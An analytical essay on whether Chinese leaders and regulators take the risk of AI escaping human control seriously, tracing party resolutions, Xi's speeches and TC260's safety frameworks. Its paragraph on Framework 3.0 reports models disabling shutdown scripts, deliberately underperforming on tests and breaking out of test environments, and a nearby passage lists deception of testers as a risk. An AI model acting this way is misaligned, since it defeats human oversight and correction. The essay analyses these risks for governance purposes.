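A warning in Study Times that AI could escape human control doesn't show whether China's leaders share the worry, so analysts look for the same idea in higher-ranking texts, such as Xi's speeches and party resolutions. They then check whether officials have acted on it, such as by issuing a regulation or technical standard, or by creating an institution with staff and a budget. They also compare dates, because an author who writes after a leader's speech may only be repeating the leader.

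Matching an article's words to the leadership's is the easier part, but it can go wrong. In July 2026 some newspapers read Xi's praise of "open source and openness" as endorsing open AI models. Alex Colville traced the phrase to 2017 in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's newsletter *AI Under Heaven—01*. It seems to have meant sharing any research or technology that could help China's AI development, which would mean Xi had promised less than the newspapers thought.

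Loss of control is a good theme to test, because officials have left a series of dated texts about it.

### The Third Plenum and the Politburo

Concordia AI found warnings about extreme risks in party newspapers in its Spring 2024 report, but no sign that the top leaders were giving those risks more priority in public. The leaders had mentioned human control of AI mostly to foreign audiences. Xi endorsed it in October 2023 in an initiative on global governance, and Premier Li Qiang called it a red line at Davos in January 2024, as Concordia AI noted in its review of 2024.

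In July 2024 the Third Plenum resolution called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The resolution was one of the party's highest-ranking documents and dealt with domestic policy, but the clause is short and the drafters named no particular danger. Sheehan concluded from the clause's place in the resolution that it concerned large-scale threats to the public, and also read the official commentary that followed, which was mixed. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, but not the extreme risks that worry safety researchers abroad. An op-ed in People's Daily came much closer to those risks by calling for research on "frontier safety technology" for large models.

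The party also issued a study guide to the resolution. According to Concordia AI, the guide emphasised that safety must not be sacrificed for development and urged "forward-looking prevention". The passage doesn't identify a risk, but it is probably more authoritative than a similar one in a signed article, because officials use such guides to learn how to interpret a resolution.

Nine months later, an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk wrote that the plenum's clause had "yet to bear any substantive fruit", apart from a new association of AI safety experts that seemed to exist mostly to talk to foreigners.

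The contributor was writing about the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. Specialists came away from the short readout of that session with different impressions. Concordia AI stressed that the Chinese government had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented", and wrote that the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response was among the most specific statements on safety mechanisms in any high-level document. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, writing in DigiChina's forum, called the passage Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date and expected regulation to follow soon.

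In the same forum, Helen Toner of CSET was more struck by how little had changed since 2018. She pointed out that the readout did not mention generative AI, large language models, agents, AGI or superintelligence.

Some of this disagreement is only about emphasis. Concordia had also noticed that the readout avoided terms such as AGI, and its analysts Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou wrote in the forum that Xi's speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's position on safety. They found it unusual for such a document to have a whole paragraph on safety. In CSET's translation, that paragraph is one of six summarising Xi's remarks, and four of the others are mostly about developing AI.

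The silence about AGI is harder to interpret. Toner suggested that the party did not want to focus on the newer issues, at least in front of outsiders and perhaps in its own thinking too. She took the specialty of the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, as further evidence.

A later warning from Zheng weakens her argument. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference, he said publicly in July 2025 that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly make themselves more capable. He may have said nothing like this to the Politburo, but his specialty was evidently a poor basis for inferring what worried him.

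The other event was Xi's speech to the same conference a year later, which is available as both a summary and a full text. The summary, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), omits his sentence about loss of control and keeps only the older phrase about human control. If officials had released only the summary, analysts would have concluded that he avoided the subject. Toner cautioned that the 2025 readout was "only one brief glimpse", and the same caution applies to what it omits.

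Analysts also disagreed about where the new wording on monitoring came from. ChinaTalk's contributor thought it resembled a document that the new association of safety experts had circulated at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and concluded that the top leaders were listening to scientists worried about safety. Wagner and Zhou found more ordinary precedents in AI ethics guidelines from 2021 and a revised national emergency plan. Their explanation is at least as good. The Third Plenum resolution had already used "monitoring, early warning" for biological safety, so the phrase may simply be how party drafters write about emergencies.

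### The safety framework and Xi's speech

China's regulators addressed the risk of losing control of AI earlier and more explicitly than its leaders did. In September 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, this was the first time China had spelled out how humans might lose control of AI. The drafters wrote that they couldn't rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control.

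The second version, in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes its proposals for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations, and for keeping sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training.

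Sheehan and Singer also concluded that TC260 wrote the framework mainly for a domestic audience, not as diplomacy. That makes it better evidence of what officials think than a speech at Davos. The first version had already led to standards inside China, and TC260 released the second at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN meetings where China launched a different AI initiative. The evidence for a foreign audience was that TC260 had published an official English translation and tied the first version to Xi's 2023 initiative.

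In 2026 the leaders began to use similar language. In June Li Qiang warned that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments were slow to regulate, according to the OECD's machine-written summary, *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July by calling for AI that is "always under human control". He said that "we must" constantly refine measures "to forestall loss of control", according to the official English version, *Full text* (Xi 2026).

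In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI. Xi had raised loss of control at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. Arcesati wasn't convinced that China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about alignment. An essay published in the party's top theory journal the day before the speech seemed to treat human control more broadly, as the preservation of human judgment and power in an age of AI. Arcesati used this lower-ranking text to interpret Xi's speech, which is sensible, but added that the interpretation depends on taking the essay at face value.

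Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", which Arcesati thought might show concern about flaws in the models themselves. The safety framework uses the same two Chinese terms. Its third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), lists models that deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions as inherent risks, and AI escaping human control as a secondary risk. This fits Arcesati's suggestion, but the inherent risks also include biased training data and foreign countries cutting off China's chip supply, so Xi could have used the term without thinking of misbehaving models.

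TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, the drafters write that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, and they ask whether it will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. They also describe reported incidents in which models disabled their shutdown script, deliberately did worse on tests, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The preface is far more specific than anything the leaders have said in public.

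The third version also borrows heavily from Xi. The preface opens with a passage from his speech, and the principle on loss of control repeats his list of measures: laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But TC260 had adopted the words "preventing loss of control" ten months before he used similar ones. Xi's speechwriters may have taken the idea from the regulators, who later borrowed his wording.

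### Why the dates do not show influence

| Date | Source | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2021 | Science ministry's expert committee | AI must always be under human control |
| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | Almost the same phrase |
| November–December 2023 | Gao Wen, in two party newspapers | AI could cause human extinction |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum resolution | Oversight systems for AI safety |
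| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | AI might compete with humans for control |
| April 2025 | Politburo readout | "Unprecedented" risks, monitoring, early warning |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | A principle of preventing loss of control |
| July 2026 | Xi in Shanghai | "Forestall loss of control" |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Self-improving AI, plus Xi's wording |

The two rows before Gao's articles show that officials were already writing about human control in 2021 and that Xi had endorsed the idea by October 2023, just before the articles came out. Without those rows, it would look as if a warning in the party press had taken 32 months to reach Xi. Gao went much further than Xi, but he may have felt freer to do so because Xi had raised the subject.

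The newspaper's authors and the leaders could also have been reacting separately to the same events. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, DeepSeek's models made AI a more urgent subject for China's leaders in early 2025, and then AI agents began to misbehave in the ways TC260 describes. Authors reacting to the same events as officials will usually publish first, because one person can write an article much faster than a party can agree on a resolution. Articles would therefore tend to come before policies even if no official had read them.

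A citation, or distinctive wording that appeared first in Study Times, would be better evidence of influence. Citations and shared wording make Xi's influence on TC260 easy to see, but none of these analysts has traced an official phrase on loss of control back to a Study Times article. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says more generally that many academic debates about AI governance seem to have had little effect on policymaking.

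The articles might still have predicted the change without causing it. To show that, we would need a forecast that someone based on them at the time. Concordia AI wrote in early 2025 that the plenum's clause on AI safety "will certainly be implemented", but it based this forecast on the authority of the resolution, not on anything in the party's newspapers.

By 2026, an analyst could make the case for Chinese concern about AI without using party newspapers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, collected statements from Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists in its July 2026 memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. The memo cites Xi, Li Qiang, an ambassador to the United Nations and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, among others, but no text from the Central Party School or its newspaper, Study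 Times. The memo was meant to show that China wants to cooperate, so MIRI had every reason to include a striking article from Study Times if it knew of one. For the same reason, it left out evidence to the contrary.

### Whether the safety language is serious

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a safety pledge, which Singer took as a sign of agreement with developers abroad. Colville, while at China Media Project, later applied his warning about the political meaning of "safety" to the pledge. Ten of the companies had helped draft the chatbot standards he criticised, so he thinks those standards are a good guide to what the companies meant by safety. He also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two named none and praised the government's work instead.

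A commenter on an internet forum is more dismissive. The commenter sorts passages in party documents into three kinds: central ones, which show what the leaders are thinking about; performative ones, which keep the party's story consistent; and truisms, which let officials claim later that they had considered a problem. The commenter considers everything the party has written about AI safety performative or a truism. The Third Plenum clause lists AI beside biological hazards and natural disasters, and the commenter counts even this against it, arguing that the party will not act strongly on any of them.

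Party documents contain a lot of filler, so the three categories are useful. But the commenter's only way to tell which passage belongs in which category is to start from a low opinion of the party's motives. The commenter also admitted relying mostly on impressions and not having found the text of the study guide. The argument about the list is weak too, because the list includes food and drug safety, which China certainly regulates. Sorting the passages by what officials did afterwards would be better.

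Officials did a fair amount to follow up on the two frameworks, which suggests that they see the warning about loss of control as more than a truism. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft list of standards to write, including some on loss of control. Ten days after the second, Sheehan and Singer report, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, these require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

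Still, most of this work is guidance or preparation. Sheehan and Singer agree with Colville that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they expect it to remain prominent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* points out that the first national standards on AI security, released in 2025, dealt with current harms and not frontier risks. That September, TC260 published guidelines on emergency response, which the Politburo had asked for, but according to *AI Safety in China #23* they do not explicitly address frontier risks either.

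Even the third framework is voluntary. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said in a television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick for judging companies, which gives it some force. But TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) in the framework's general principles. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control from AGI as only a medium-to-low governance priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

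The institutions are weaker than the standards. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that a new body for testing frontier AI, like the British and American safety institutes, would be an especially strong sign of how seriously China takes the problem. The association that China launched in February 2025 has eminent leaders, including Yao. But later that year, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own and worked mainly on relations with other countries. Evidence that the association had begun testing models inside China would show concern much more strongly than another speech, as would a law requiring companies to guard against loss of control. A foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.
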